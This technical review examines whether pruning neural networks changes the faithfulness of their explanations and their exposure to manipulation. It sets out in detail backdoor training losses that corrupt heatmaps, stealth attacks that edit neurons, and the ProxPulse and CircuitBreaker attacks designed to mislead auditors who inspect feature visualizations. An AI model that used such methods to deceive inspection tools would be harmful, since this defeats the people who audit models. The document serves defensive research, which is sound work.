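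The researchers tested the models on eight sets of questions and classification tasks. They explained the predictions with LIME and Kernel SHAP, which hide different parts of a text and estimate from the model's responses how much each word or token mattered. To calculate comprehensiveness, their main measure of faithfulness, they removed the highest-ranked tokens and recorded the average drop in the model's confidence. A score near zero means the supposedly important tokens made little difference. The table gives LIME's scores on BoolQ, a set of yes-or-no questions, for two 32-layer models.

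| Attention layers removed | Mistral 7B, accuracy | Mistral 7B, comprehensiveness | Llama-3 8B, accuracy | Llama-3 8B, comprehensiveness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 83.6% | 0.344 | 82.1% | 0.384 |
| 1 | 83.6% | 0.347 | 82.0% | 0.088 |
| 4 | 83.5% | 0.334 | 82.2% | 0.342 |
| 8 | 83.0% | 0.316 | 82.3% | 0.336 |
| 12 | 77.2% | 0.195 | 80.0% | 0.333 |
| 16 | 50.1% | −0.003 | 80.7% | 0.373 |

For Mistral, faithfulness and accuracy fell together. For Llama-3, removing one layer left accuracy almost unchanged but cut comprehensiveness by more than three quarters, and removing three more layers restored most of it. A study that tested only one level of pruning could therefore find a severe loss of faithfulness or hardly any, depending on the level.

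Tropeano and colleagues found that pruning made explanations less faithful in 67 of 80 combinations of model, task and explanation method. Llama-3 accounts for eight of the 13 exceptions. However, a higher faithfulness score does not guarantee a better model. In tweet sentiment classification, removing 16 layers from Llama-3 raised its comprehensiveness, a measure of faithfulness, from 0.016 to 0.272 but lowered its accuracy from 52% to 35%.

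Part of the general decline may come from how the measure works. The researchers note that pruning tends to lower a model's confidence, which leaves less confidence to lose. Suppose removing the important tokens reduces an unpruned model's confidence from 0.9 to 0.3 and a pruned model's from 0.6 to 0.2. Both fall by two thirds, but comprehensiveness, the absolute drop, is 0.6 for the first and 0.4 for the second. Khalid and colleagues avoid this problem in their medical study by dividing each drop by the starting confidence.

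Four people also marked the words they considered relevant in a small sample of texts. Agreement between their marks and LIME's rankings declined only slightly as more layers were pruned, although the annotators often disagreed with one another. The pruned models' explanations thus looked nearly as sensible to a person as before, even where the highlighted words had less influence on the answer.

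## Why might pruning make manipulation harder or easier?

Pruning might help or hinder an attacker, depending partly on what the attacker alters. An attacker who alters an image needs small pixel changes to have a large effect inside the network, and pruning could weaken or strengthen that effect. Altering the network itself requires weights that can change without reducing accuracy, and pruning removes some of those weights. Most of the relevant theory covers unpruned networks or attacks on predictions, so applying it to explanations of pruned networks requires further argument.

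### How curvature limits attacks on heatmaps

An attacker who changes an image x by δ alters a gradient heatmap only if the gradient of the class score S at x + δ differs from the gradient at x. For a small change, Ghorbani and colleagues approximate the difference as

∇S(x + δ) − ∇S(x) ≈ Hδ,

where H, the Hessian, is a table of second derivatives. The entry in row i and column j is the rate at which pixel i's gradient changes as pixel j changes. Large entries mean high curvature.

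In an invented example, an image has two pixels and the class score has a gradient of (3, 1), so the first pixel matters most. Raising either pixel lowers its own gradient at a rate of 100 and raises the other pixel's gradient at the same rate; these rates are the score's curvature. An attacker who raises the first pixel by 0.01 and lowers the second by 0.01 changes the gradient by (−2, 2), to (1, 3), and the heatmap now highlights the wrong pixel. The class score stays the same because the gradient adds 0.02 and the curvature subtracts 0.02. With a tenth of the curvature, the same change to the image would give a gradient of (2.8, 1.2), and the first pixel would still matter most.

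A linear model, S = w·x, has no curvature, so its heatmap is w for every image and altering the image can't change it. Ghorbani and colleagues also consider S = g(w·x), where g is a curved function. Changing the image by δ changes every entry of this model's gradient by the same relative amount, (w·δ)g″/g′. If the attacker moves each pixel by ε in the direction given by the sign of its weight, w·δ equals ε times the sum of the absolute weights. For d equal weights with a total Euclidean length of 1, that is ε√d, which is why larger images are more fragile.

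Pruning can reduce √d in this formula, but that is not evidence that it protects a heatmap's pattern. For example, removing 90% of 10,000 equal weights, then rescaling the rest to length 1, reduces √d from 100 to about 32. But the formula describes a single function, where an attack changes every entry of the heatmap by the same factor. The heatmap therefore doesn't change at all once its scores are rescaled to add up to 1, as they were in Ghorbani and colleagues' experiments. An attacker can change the pattern only in a network that combines several such functions.

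In *Explanations can be manipulated and geometry is to blame*, Dombrowski, Alber and colleagues (2019) found that they could give one image the heatmap of another with hardly any effect on the network's output, and they explain this geometrically. With two pixels, the images that receive exactly the same score as the original form a curve, like a contour line on a map. With more pixels, they form a surface. The gradient always points at right angles to this surface. An attacker who must keep the score constant can move only along the surface, so the heatmap changes only where the surface bends. Moving a distance of 0.1 turns the gradient by about half a degree on a circle with a radius of 10, but by 57 degrees on a circle with a radius of 0.1.

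They prove that, for two nearby images p and q on the surface,

‖n(p) − n(q)‖ ≤ |λ| × d(p, q) ≤ (βC/c) × d(p, q).

Here n is the gradient rescaled to length 1, d is the distance along the surface, and λ is the largest curvature nearby. C depends on the size of the weights in every layer, and c is a lower limit on the length of the gradient. The theorem covers networks that use softplus, a smooth version of the function that replaces negative numbers with zero. β measures how sharply softplus bends. On a folded surface, two images with almost identical pixels can be far apart along the surface, so a small ε does not guarantee a small d.

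The proposed remedy is to compute the heatmap with β at around 1, leaving the network unchanged. Attacks aimed directly at this smoothed heatmap were still much less successful than attacks on the ordinary one. This supports the idea that lower curvature makes manipulation harder, but the remedy lowers curvature through the activation function rather than by removing weights.

### Does pruning lower curvature?

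Dombrowski, Anders and colleagues (2020), in *Towards Robust Explanations for Deep Neural Networks*, give a limit on H that depends on the weights. For a fully connected network with two layers and softplus functions, it is

‖H‖ ≤ (β/4) × (‖W₁‖²‖W₂‖ + ‖W₁‖²‖W₂‖²),

where the norm ‖W‖ is the square root of the sum of a layer's squared weights. Setting any weight to zero lowers this limit, or at least never raises it. The reduction may be slight, because magnitude pruning removes the weights that contribute least. In the earlier example of eight weights, pruning to 50% sparsity lowers the norm from 1.39 to 1.35. If the norms of both layers fell in that proportion, the limit would fall by 8% to 10%. Heavier pruning does more. If the weights follow a bell curve, the largest tenth account for 44% of the sum of squares, so 90% sparsity lowers each norm by a third and the limit by 71% to 81%.

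However, lowering the limit on H does not necessarily protect the heatmap. The pattern depends on curvature relative to the length of the gradient, which is why c appears in the 2019 theorem. Halving every weight in the last layer halves both H and the gradient, so the attacker can change the pattern just as much as before. If pruning shrinks the gradient faster than it shrinks H, manipulation could become easier. This is a realistic possibility at high sparsity, because Khalid and colleagues found that magnitude pruning without retraining could reduce almost all the gradients used by Grad-CAM to nearly zero.

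Retraining can also undo the reduction by enlarging the surviving weights. *On the Stability of the Jacobian Matrix in Deep Neural Networks* (2025) studies networks pruned before training. For very wide layers, multiplying the weights that survive random pruning by 1/√(1 − s), where s is the sparsity, restores the unpruned network's sensitivity to its inputs. At 90% sparsity, the factor is about 3.2. The result concerns first derivatives, not curvature.

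The best experimental support for the role of weight size comes from experiments with weight decay, which keeps weights small during training. Dombrowski, Anders and colleagues trained networks on CIFAR-10, added random noise to the test images and measured the correlation between the original and noisy images' heatmaps. More weight decay gave more stable heatmaps. Moderate decay left accuracy about the same, but strong decay reduced it drastically. Combining weight decay with softplus and a training penalty on H raised the average correlation for gradient maps from 0.32 to 0.73.

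These results don't carry over easily to pruning. The noise was random, whereas an attacker would search for the most damaging change. Weight decay penalises the largest weights most, whereas magnitude pruning leaves them unchanged. Directly penalising H reduced curvature substantially but barely shrank the weights, so a network can have low curvature without small weights.

In the more common ReLU networks, which replace negative numbers with zero, the gradient changes only where the image crosses the boundary between two linear regions. For a network with one hidden layer, S = Σⱼ vⱼ max(0, wⱼ·x), crossing the boundary of unit j changes the gradient by vⱼwⱼ. Filter pruning removes the boundary, while weight pruning usually keeps it but deletes some of the entries in wⱼ. Pruning by magnitude removes mainly small changes or small parts of changes, and an attacker would rather use the large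 ones.

*Getting Away with More Network Pruning* (Cai, Nguyen and colleagues, 2023) shows that sparsity reduces the expected maximum number of regions. Fewer regions should give an attacker fewer boundaries to use, but this maximum covers the whole input space, and an attacker needs only one suitable boundary near the image. The paper also reports that pruning affects accuracy much as sparsity affects the number of regions, so a network with far fewer boundaries may classify less accurately.

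Research on pruning also uses the word "flatness", to mean that the function changes slowly as the weights change. According to *How Sparse Can We Prune A Deep Network* (2023), developers can prune networks more heavily if they are flatter in this sense. This kind of flatness has little to do with heatmaps, because an attack on a heatmap depends on how the gradient changes as the pixels change.

Measuring H before and after pruning would be more informative than comparing limits. Dombrowski, Anders and colleagues estimate the size of H by multiplying it by random vectors, which takes only two backward passes per vector. *Provable Robust Saliency-based Explanations* (2022) includes a comparison method that computes the size of H exactly for every training example. Either technique would work on a small pruned network. Even a large fall in curvature would protect only against altered images,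 because an attacker who retrains the weights can change the curvature too.

### Why smaller activations do not protect a label

Unit labels come from activations, not gradients, so the curvature argument does not apply to them directly. Even if a pruned network's smaller weights led to smaller activations, altered probe images would not necessarily have less effect on its Network Dissection labels. This argument rests on the method's definition and invented numbers, not on a published experiment.

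Multiplying all of a unit's activations by a positive constant m does not change the unit's label. If T is the threshold that only the top 0.5% of its activations exceed, the new threshold is mT, because the same activations are still the largest. An activation a at any position becomes ma, and ma ≥ mT exactly when a ≥ T, so the mask contains the same pixels and every concept keeps its IoU. This is also true when the probe set contains altered images, so an alteration that changed the label before the rescaling will also change it afterwards. Rescaling also leaves MILAN's choice of regions unchanged, because MILAN uses the highest-ranked images and a percentile threshold.

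The difficulty of manipulating a unit depends on how far an attacker can shift its activations relative to their spread. The table shows one bus pixel and one bed pixel in four versions of a unit. The "largest shift" is the most the attacker can raise or lower an activation within a given ε.

| Version of the unit | Bus pixel | Bed pixel | Threshold | Largest shift | After the attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
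| Unpruned | 10 | 6 | 8 | 3 | Bus 7, bed 9: bed replaces bus in the mask |
| All activations halved | 5 | 3 | 4 | 1.5 | Bus 3.5, bed 4.5: bed replaces bus |
| Pruned, activations closer together | 8.5 | 7.5 | 8 | 1 | Bus 7.5, bed 8.5: bed replaces bus |
| Pruned, spread unchanged | 10 | 6 | 8 | 1 | Bus 9, bed 7: mask unchanged |

In both pruned versions, the attacker can shift an activation only a third as far as in the unpruned unit. This prevents the swap only if the activations stay as spread out as they were before pruning.

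How easily an attacker can change the label also depends on the gap between the best concept's IoU and the second-best concept's. Suppose a bus and a bed each cover 100 pixels, and a unit's mask has 30 pixels on the bus and 10 on the bed. The IoUs are 30/110, or 0.27, and 10/130, or 0.08. An attacker who replaces bus pixels with bed pixels needs 11 swaps to change the label. If pruning leaves the mask with 22 pixels on the bus and 18 on the bed, the IoUs are 0.19 and 0.15, and three swaps are enough. If a given ε allows eight swaps in the original network but only four in the pruned one, the attacker can change only the pruned unit's label, even though that unit's mask is harder to alter.

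Weight pruning can affect both the spread and the gap, because a unit that loses some of its inputs responds to a different pattern. But if a developer prunes filters from only one layer and does not retrain, the surviving units in that layer receive the same inputs as before, so their labels and the changes needed to alter them stay the same. The layer's attack success rate may still fall if the pruned units were the ones with narrow gaps, even though no surviving label has become harder to change.

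### Spare parameters and altered weights

*Fairwashing Explanations with Off-Manifold Detergent* (2020) gives a theoretical reason why an attacker can retrain a network to change its explanations without reducing its accuracy. Real images occupy a thin slice of the space of all possible pixel values. A network's scores on real images determine how the score changes along that slice, but not how it changes in directions leading out of it. For example, suppose the second of two pixels is zero in every real image. The functions S = x₁ and S = x₁ + 100x₂ then give every real image the same score, but their gradients are (1, 0) and (1, 100). A heatmap of the second gradient highlights a pixel that never affects the score of a real image.

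The theorem concerns mathematical functions, so a particular network must still have enough parameters to represent the altered function. Pruning might therefore make manipulation harder. In the two-pixel example, this attack becomes impossible if a developer deletes the unused second weight and prevents anyone from restoring it. Bareeva and colleagues found that manipulation reduced accuracy more in small networks than in large ones, which also fits this argument. But if an attacker has already set the second weight to 100, magnitude pruning will keep it because it is large.

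Tyukin, Higham and colleagues (2021), in *The Feasibility and Inevitability of Stealth Attacks*, analyse spare capacity in attacks on predictions. The owner of a network tests it with a secret set of validation inputs. The attacker can edit the network and wants to change its output for one chosen input, the trigger, without the owner noticing. One way is to add a single neuron's output to the score:

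F′(z) = F(z) + D × max(0, w·z − b),

where z is the network's internal representation of the input. The attacker chooses w and b so that w·z is above b for the trigger but below it for the validation inputs. With invented numbers, suppose that w·z is 5 for the trigger and at most 4 for the validation inputs. Setting b to 4.5 and D to 20 adds 10 to the trigger's score and exactly zero to all the others. The attacker needs only a limit on how many validation inputs there are and on how far their representations lie from the origin. Success is likely because, in a space with many dimensions, few points lie far along any one chosen direction.

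Tyukin and colleagues show that modifying one existing neuron can be enough, and they attribute this to over-parameterization, or having more parameters than the task needs. Pruning might therefore help as a defence, since removing units that do little leaves the attacker fewer to reuse. But judging by their formulas, the benefit may be small. Earlier bounds on the probability of success could not exceed 1 − M/2ⁿ, where M is the number of validation inputs and n is the number of dimensions of z. If filter pruning cut n from 500 to 50 and there were 10,000 validation inputs, that ceiling would still be within one billionth of 1. Weight pruning normally leaves n unchanged. In the newer attack, the probability can be arbitrarily close to 1 for any fixed n, if the attacker is precise enough and can find inputs that produce the required representations.

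Pruning is also easy for such an attacker to reverse. The deleted weights in a weight-pruned network are often stored as zeros, which anyone who can edit the weights can overwrite. Tyukin and colleagues' definition of an attack even includes adding neurons. An auditor would need a trusted record of which weights should be zero and which units should exist.

A stealth attack changes a prediction and needs only a single neuron to do so. An attack on explanations must keep predictions the same, and replacing the images that most activate each unit in a layer may take far more spare capacity. Pruning could therefore hinder manipulation of a whole layer without stopping a stealth attack.

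### How compressibility can concentrate sensitivity

*On the Interaction of Compressibility and Adversarial Robustness* (Barsbey, Ribeiro and colleagues, 2025) argues that the properties that make a network easy to prune can also make it easier to attack. The paper calls a layer compressible if a few of its parts account for nearly all of its weight. Those parts may be units, each corresponding to one row of the layer's weight table, or singular values, which measure how strongly the layer stretches its input in different directions.

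For example, two layers with singular values of (5, 5, 5, 5) and (10, 0, 0, 0) have the same Frobenius norm, because the squares add up to 100 in both cases. In the first layer, an input change of size 0.1 shifts the output by 0.5 in any of the four directions. In the second, an attacker can aim the same change at the one sensitive direction and shift the output by 1.0. The second layer is also easy to compress, because the other three directions contribute nothing.

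Their bound for compressible units concerns ‖W‖∞, the largest sum of absolute weights in any row. An attacker who may change each of the layer's inputs by up to ε can shift a unit by at most ε‖W‖∞ before the activation function. For a layer with h units and h inputs, the bound is

‖W‖∞ ≤ (1 − t)/(1 − g) × (√(hr) + hu)/k × ‖W‖.

The other symbols have these meanings:

- k is the number of dominant rows, and t is the share of the total row size that lies outside them.
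- g is the relative difference between the largest and the smallest dominant row.
- r is the number of dominant weights within each row, and u is the relative size of the other weights in the row.

If h is 100 and t, g and u are zero, the limit is ‖W‖ when all 100 rows and all 100 weights in each row count as dominant. It rises to 10‖W‖ if only 10 rows are dominant, then falls to 5‖W‖ if only 25 weights in each row are dominant as well. For a given norm, concentrating the weight in a few filters therefore raises the limit, while concentrating it in a few weights within each filter lowers it. The corresponding bound for singular values does not include r, so sparsity within rows does not lower it.

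Barsbey and colleagues calculate a limit for the whole network by multiplying the limits for all its layers and correcting for how well the sensitive directions of neighbouring layers line up. In a two-class task with a standard logistic loss, an attack can raise the average loss by at most the attack budget times this network-wide limit times the size of the final weights. The proof assumes a fully connected network with layers of equal width and no bias terms, the constants a layer normally adds to its sums. A network with a higher upper limit can be more vulnerable, but isn't necessarily. Barsbey and colleagues also prove lower limits for single layers, which rise as fewer parts dominate.

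The comparison holds ‖W‖ fixed, but deleting the smallest filters from a trained network lowers it. The largest row stays the same, so ‖W‖∞ does not rise. The danger is that training concentrates the weight in a few filters before pruning, or that retraining enlarges the surviving filters afterwards.

Most of the experiments therefore compare unpruned networks that differ in how compressible they are. In the table, a penalty during fine-tuning pushes whole units towards zero in two vision transformers, ViT on CIFAR-10 and Swin on photographs of house numbers.

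| Strength of penalty | ViT, clean accuracy | ViT, accuracy under attack | Swin, clean accuracy | Swin, accuracy under attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 92.0% | 38.3% | 88.9% | 38.4% |
| 0.01 | 89.3% | 21.9% | 88.0% | 32.6% |
| 0.05 | 87.3% | 12.3% | 88.1% | 15.5% |
| 0.1 | 82.9% | 11.1% | 87.5% | 8.3% |

Swin's clean accuracy fell by only 1.4 percentage points, while its accuracy under attack fell by more than three quarters, so a general loss of ability can't explain the larger drop. The pattern also appeared in convolutional networks, although in some, a very weak penalty slightly improved robustness before stronger ones reduced it.

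Barsbey and colleagues also pruned filters from an adversarially trained ResNet-18. As they removed more filters, accuracy under attack after fine-tuning fell much faster than clean accuracy, even when the fine-tuning included attacked images. Networks that became compressible during training tolerated heavy pruning better than the others, but they were never as robust as the ordinary network before pruning.

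Adding a penalty that pushed individual weights towards zero offset some of the harm from compressible units, as the r in the bound predicts, but not the harm from dominant singular values. The theory therefore gives more reason to worry about filter pruning than about weight pruning, at least when the attacker's limit applies to each pixel separately.

These results all concern predictions, but some of the measurements also matter for unit labels. In a small network trained on handwritten digits, the researchers divided the size of the shift an attack caused in the hidden layer's activations by the size of the original activations. This ratio rose as the network became more compressible. Multiplying all the activations by a constant would not change the ratio, so it avoids the scaling problem described above. The increase suggests that altered probe images could cause larger relative shifts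 in the activations of a more compressible network. But the ratio covers the whole layer, while a label depends on where one unit's activations lie relative to its threshold.

Compressibility also made networks more vulnerable to universal perturbations, which are single patterns of pixel changes that cause errors on many images. Evenly enlarging the weights strengthened ordinary attacks but not universal ones. Sensitive directions that many images share might help a developer who has to alter thousands of probe images. One pattern might also shift several units at once, which would make it easier to change a whole layer's labels with a single altered probe set.

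## What happens when explanation attacks are tried on pruned networks?

No published study appears to have run the probe-image attack of Srivastava and colleagues on a network with pruned weights or filters, so it is not known from experiment how often an attacker could still change unit 191's label from "bus" to "bed" after pruning. The direct evidence comes from attacks that alter the weights instead of the probe images. Pruning neurons did not reliably remove a backdoor that produces false heatmaps. Removing most of the weights behind one manipulated unit restored its original picture, but a later attack that accounted for this kind of pruning succeeded.

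### Studies that come close

Tan's *Evaluating Explanation Robustness to Model Pruning* uses "robustness" to mean the stability of explanations when networks are pruned. It does not test attacks on the pruned networks, although its title suggests that it does.

Zee, Lakshmana and Nwogu (2022), in *Towards Understanding the Behaviors of Pretrained Compressed Convolutional Models*, studied both heatmaps and attacks on pruned networks, but separately. They judged by eye that heatmaps for photographs of house numbers focused on the digits better after pruning. They then attacked networks trained on CIFAR-10 to change their predictions. The attack cut accuracy from 81.1% to 47.3% in the unpruned network, and from 74.8% to 45.1% in a network with 20% of its weights pruned.

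Zee and colleagues conclude that the pruned network handled the attack slightly better, because it lost 29.7 percentage points of accuracy instead of 33.8. But it had fewer correct answers to lose. The unpruned network lost 42% of its correct answers and the pruned network lost 40%, and with 1,000 test images a gap that small could easily be chance. The experiment gives no information about whether the heatmaps had become harder to manipulate.

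### A backdoor that changes only the heatmap

In *Backdoor Attacks on the DNN Interpretation System*, Fang and Choromanska (2020) pruned networks whose explanations an attacker had manipulated. In their scenario, a clinic downloads a network that detects diseases in chest X-rays. The network's diagnoses and heatmaps look right in every test. But when an X-ray contains a moiré pattern, the faint wavy lines that appear when someone photographs a screen, the heatmap moves away from the diseased area while the diagnosis stays about the same. The pattern that causes this change is called a trigger. For a second set of networks, which identify bird species, the trigger was a popular photo filter. Both triggers can occur in ordinary images, so a user could activate the backdoor by accident.

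The attacker starts with a normally trained network and makes copies of some training images with the trigger added, keeping the correct class labels. Further training then uses one loss for clean images and another for triggered ones:

L_clean = (βL_C + αL_S) ÷ (α + β + 1)

L_triggered = (βL_C + L_P) ÷ (α + β + 1)

L_C is the ordinary classification loss. L_S is the mean squared difference between the current heatmap and the original network's heatmap for the same image, which keeps the explanations of clean images intact. The constants α and β weight the terms. In one attack on VGG19, α was 10 and β was 0.2, so L_S had 50 times the weight of L_C.

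L_P depends on the attacker's goal. The targeted attack uses the penalty from location fooling, with a false map that is bright along the image border. The non-targeted attack uses a version of top-k fooling, where L_P is the sum of the squared scores on the k pixels that ranked highest in the original heatmap. With k = 2 and scores of 0.9 and 0.8 on those pixels, L_P is 0.81 + 0.64 = 1.45. If training lowers the scores to 0.1 and 0.2, L_P falls to 0.05.

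Fang and Choromanska attacked three heatmap methods. SimpleGrad is the plain gradient map, while VisualBackProp builds its map from the activations of the convolutional layers, without using gradients. The table shows the results of the targeted attack before any pruning. The last column gives top-1 accuracy for the bird classifiers and AUROC for the X-ray network. AUROC measures how well the network ranks patients with a disease above those without it (0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect).

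| Network and heatmap method | Fooling success with trigger | Correct heatmaps without trigger | Performance without trigger (original network in brackets) |
|---|---|---|---|
| VGG19, Grad-CAM | 99.5% | 99.4% | 79.9% (80.6%) |
| VGG19, SimpleGrad | 79.1% | 94.6% | 73.3% (80.6%) |
| VGG19, VisualBackProp | 99.7% | 92.1% | 74.4% (80.6%) |
| ResNet50, Grad-CAM | 99.8% | 99.8% | 82.3% (81.7%) |
| ResNet50, SimpleGrad | 43.5% | 90.7% | 77.7% (81.7%) |
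| ResNet50, VisualBackProp | 99.9% | 98.5% | 81.4% (81.7%) |
| DenseNet121, Grad-CAM | 83.7% | 99.9% | 0.837 (0.837) |
| DenseNet121, SimpleGrad | 75.0% | 99.0% | 0.822 (0.837) |
| DenseNet121, VisualBackProp | 94.0% | 100.0% | 0.836 (0.837) |

The researchers chose the cutoff for fooling success by eye for each network and method, so comparisons between rows are only approximate. On ResNet50, a targeted attack on all three methods at once succeeded on at least 95.7% of triggered images for every method and lowered accuracy on clean images by 1.6 points. Comparing several heatmap methods would therefore not expose an attacker who had prepared for all of them.

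### Fine-pruning as a defence

Liu, Dolan-Gavitt and Garg proposed fine-pruning in 2018 as a defence against backdoors that change predictions. According to *Backdoor Attack with Mode Mixture Latent Modification* (2024), the defender first removes the neurons that stay inactive on clean inputs, then fine-tunes the remaining network. This should weaken the backdoor because backdoors often use neurons that the network doesn't need for clean inputs. Suppose a neuron's average activation is 0.01 on clean images and 6 on images containing the trigger. It ranks near the bottom by activation on clean images, so the defender removes it early and loses almost no accuracy.

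Fang and Choromanska tested fine-pruning by removing more and more neurons from the last hidden layer and plotting fooling success and accuracy. They concluded that the defence was ineffective, because they found no point at which a defender could stop pruning with fooling success at zero and accuracy still high. For the targeted attacks, fooling success stayed high as long as accuracy did not drop significantly, and for some non-targeted attacks it rose as neurons were removed.

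The targeted attack results are more convincing. A heatmap damaged by pruning is unlikely to neatly highlight the image's border, so a high success rate probably means that the backdoor still works. The non-targeted attack succeeds whenever the original top pixels have low scores, which pruning alone could cause. If pruning scrambles a heatmap that used to highlight a bird's head, the measured fooling success rises even if the trigger has no effect. Tracking the heatmaps of clean images during pruning would separate the trigger's effect from pruning damage, but the curves show only fooling success and accuracy.

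The choice of layer also limits what the test can show. VisualBackProp starts from the activation maps of the last convolutional layer and works back towards the input. In VGG19, the last hidden layer comes after all the convolutional layers, so removing its neurons eventually lowers accuracy but cannot change the false heatmap. Fang and Choromanska give this as the reason for the shape of those curves.

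This kind of pruning can change the weights Grad-CAM gives to activation maps, but not the maps themselves, because only the gradients that set the weights pass through the hidden layer. Pruning changes the heatmap's pattern only if it changes the weights relative to one another. For example, if two maps have weights of 1.0 and 0.5 and pruning halves both, the heatmap is the same after rescaling.

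Another of their experiments suggests why the defence struggles even where it could have an effect. They recorded the activations of the last hidden layer for 320 pairs of clean and triggered images and tried to sort them into two groups, but in most cases the groups overlapped. An ordinary backdoor has to change the predicted class, which requires some difference near the output, but a heatmap backdoor has to keep the class the same, so the last hidden layer may respond to a triggered image much as it does to a clean one. That layer may therefore have no idle neurons for the defender to remove.

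This is evidence against only one version of fine-pruning. Fang and Choromanska describe removing neurons but not the fine-tuning that should follow, and they pruned a single layer. *Backdoor Attack with Mode Mixture Latent Modification* instead prunes the last convolutional layer, which would be a harder test for a heatmap backdoor because Grad-CAM and VisualBackProp both depend on that layer. Pruning weights throughout the network would also be a harder test, but Fang and Choromanska did not try it.

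Removing the trigger from the image worked better in some cases. Fang and Choromanska smoothed the X-rays to erase the moiré pattern, which cut the success rate of the targeted attack on Grad-CAM from 83.7% to 17.5% and lowered the AUROC from 0.837 to 0.819. But the non-targeted attack on VisualBackProp still succeeded on 73.7% of images. When the trigger was a photo filter, smoothing did not help against the same Grad-CAM attack on VGG19, and the success rate stayed at 99.5%.

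### Where later heatmap backdoors hide

*Disguising Attacks with Explanation-Aware Backdoors* (Noppel, Peter and Wressnegger, 2023) extended the idea to triggers that also change the prediction. In a "red herring" attack, the network misclassifies the image and the heatmap highlights something irrelevant. In a "full disguise" attack, the network misclassifies the image but the heatmap looks as it would have without the trigger, so an auditor can't tell from it that anything is wrong.

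Their tests of countermeasures cover noise, smoothing and combinations of explanation methods, but not pruning. Their SmoothGrad result is still relevant to pruning as a defence. SmoothGrad slightly weakened an attack designed for plain gradient maps, but the attack recovered its full strength when the researchers included SmoothGrad in the attacker's training. In Fang and Choromanska's experiments, pruning failed as a defence even though the attackers had not prepared for it in this way, so an attacker who expected pruning should do at least as well.

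Kadir, Addluri and Sonntag (2024), in *Revealing Vulnerabilities of Neural Networks in Parameter Learning*, looked for the weights that such attacks change. They compared 36 attacked networks with their originals, layer by layer. Much of the attack turned out to involve batch normalization, a step that rescales each channel's activations. When the network is in use, the step computes

output = γ × (Z − μ) ÷ √(v + c) + b,

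where Z is the activation, μ and v are a mean and variance stored during training, and c is a tiny constant that prevents division by zero. Training also sets γ and b for each channel. An attacker who raises one channel's γ from 1 to 4 makes that channel count four times as much in everything that follows, without touching any filter.

After training, the proposed defence replaces this step with one that computes the mean and variance from the images being processed and leaves out γ and b. It involves no pruning or retraining. Kadir and colleagues report that it cut the attacks' success in changing predictions by about 99% and the error in the heatmaps by about 91%. Smoothing the network with softplus, which helps against altered images, did much less here. The median rank correlation between the defended Grad-CAM heatmaps and the originals stayed below 0.3.

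These results suggest another reason weight pruning might miss a heatmap backdoor. Developers who prune by magnitude usually remove filter weights and leave γ and b alone, so an attack stored in those two numbers could survive at high sparsity. Filter pruning would delete them only for the channels it removes. However, the attacker does not depend on batch normalization. Kadir and colleagues also attacked networks without it, and in those the attack changed the filter weights more. Pruning might disturb that version more, but they did not test it.

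### A false picture that disappeared when most weights were removed

The most encouraging result for pruning comes from an attack on the pictures that describe a unit. *From Feature Visualization to Visual Circuits* (Nanfack, Eickenberg and Belilovsky, 2024) introduces ProxPulse, which changes both a unit's top-activating photographs and its synthetic picture, so comparing the two no longer exposes the attack.

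ProxPulse makes every unit in a layer respond strongly to a small region around each of two target images. For unit j and target image x*, the attacker fine-tunes the network to reduce the largest value of

log(1 + C ÷ ‖fⱼ(x)‖²)

among images x within a distance of 0.02 from x*. Here fⱼ(x) is the unit's activation map and C is a million. If the map has size 10, the loss is about 9.2, and if it has size 1,000, the loss is about 0.7. Because the attacker works on the weakest response in the region, the whole region ends up with high activations. A visualization method that climbs towards higher activations then ends up there too. As in their earlier attacks, a second term preserves the network's predictions.

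An attack on AlexNet's last convolutional layer gave almost all the units nearly the same synthetic picture, while accuracy fell from 56.5% to 56.0%. The units still ranked ordinary images much as before, with an average Kendall's τ of 0.75, so the attack left most of their behaviour unchanged.

The researchers then used circuits to examine the manipulated units. A circuit is a small part of a network that reproduces the activations of one unit, called the circuit's head. It shows which earlier channels the head depends on. To find a circuit, they scored every kernel in the preceding layers. A kernel is the grid of weights that connects a channel in one layer to a channel in the next. Its score is the average of |w × ∂f/∂w| over its weights, where f is the head's activation. This is the SNIP score with f in place of the training loss. For example, a kernel with weights 0.2, −0.1, 0 and 0.3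 and derivatives 1, 4, 2 and 1 scores (0.2 + 0.4 + 0 + 0.3) ÷ 4, or about 0.23. The researchers kept the kernels with the highest scores and set the others to zero, which is a form of structured pruning.

Nanfack and colleagues first built the circuit for unit 37 with all the kernels, and the unit's picture was the false one. When they kept only 30% of the kernels, the original picture returned and the effect of the attack almost completely disappeared. (They call this a sparsity of 0.3, using "sparsity" for the share of kernels kept, not the share removed.) A unit in the previous layer behaved similarly. The attack had also hardly changed the ranking of the kernels, and at least half of the most important channels in each earlier layer were the same as before.

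A plausible explanation is that the scores came from ordinary training images, while ProxPulse mainly adds a false response to images near the two targets. Kernels that matter only for this false response would then score low and be among the first pruned. If so, pruning can remove a manipulation that depends on weights with little influence on ordinary images.

### A sparse explanation is not a pruned network

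The circuit result does not show that an ordinary pruned network would resist ProxPulse. A circuit explains only one unit. The network that makes the predictions keeps all its weights, and its unit 37 still responds to the attacker's images. Pruning a network deletes weights for every unit at once. AlexNet's last convolutional layer has 256 units, each with its own circuit, and a kernel that is useless to unit 37 may be essential to another. Magnitude pruning also ignores derivatives, so it would keep a large weight that served only the attack.

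The evidence is also narrow. The researchers judged by eye, for a few units, that the original picture had returned. Circuits reproduced the behaviour of their heads well when they kept more than half of the kernels, and less well below that, so the circuit that showed the original picture was also a poorer copy of the unit. The researchers also manipulated the full network before pruning it, whereas an auditor may face a developer who prunes the network first and then manipulates what is left.

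Still, the result suggests that an auditor could check a network for tampering by building a unit's circuit at several levels of sparsity and comparing the pictures. If the picture changes completely when the least important kernels are removed, someone may have tampered with the unit. Nanfack and colleagues note that this comparison reveals ProxPulse.

### CircuitBreaker, an attack that prepares for pruning

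Nanfack and colleagues then designed CircuitBreaker, which goes after the circuit directly. It keeps the head's own picture roughly as it was and changes which earlier channels seem to matter. For each kernel that originally ranked near the top, with score A_top, and each lower-ranked kernel, with score A_other, the attacker adds a penalty of

max(0, A_top − A_other).

If the scores are 0.8 and 0.5, the penalty is 0.3. It reaches zero once the score of the kernel that used to rank lower matches the other kernel's score. The attacker fine-tunes the network to minimize the sum of these penalties while keeping its predictions close to the original ones.

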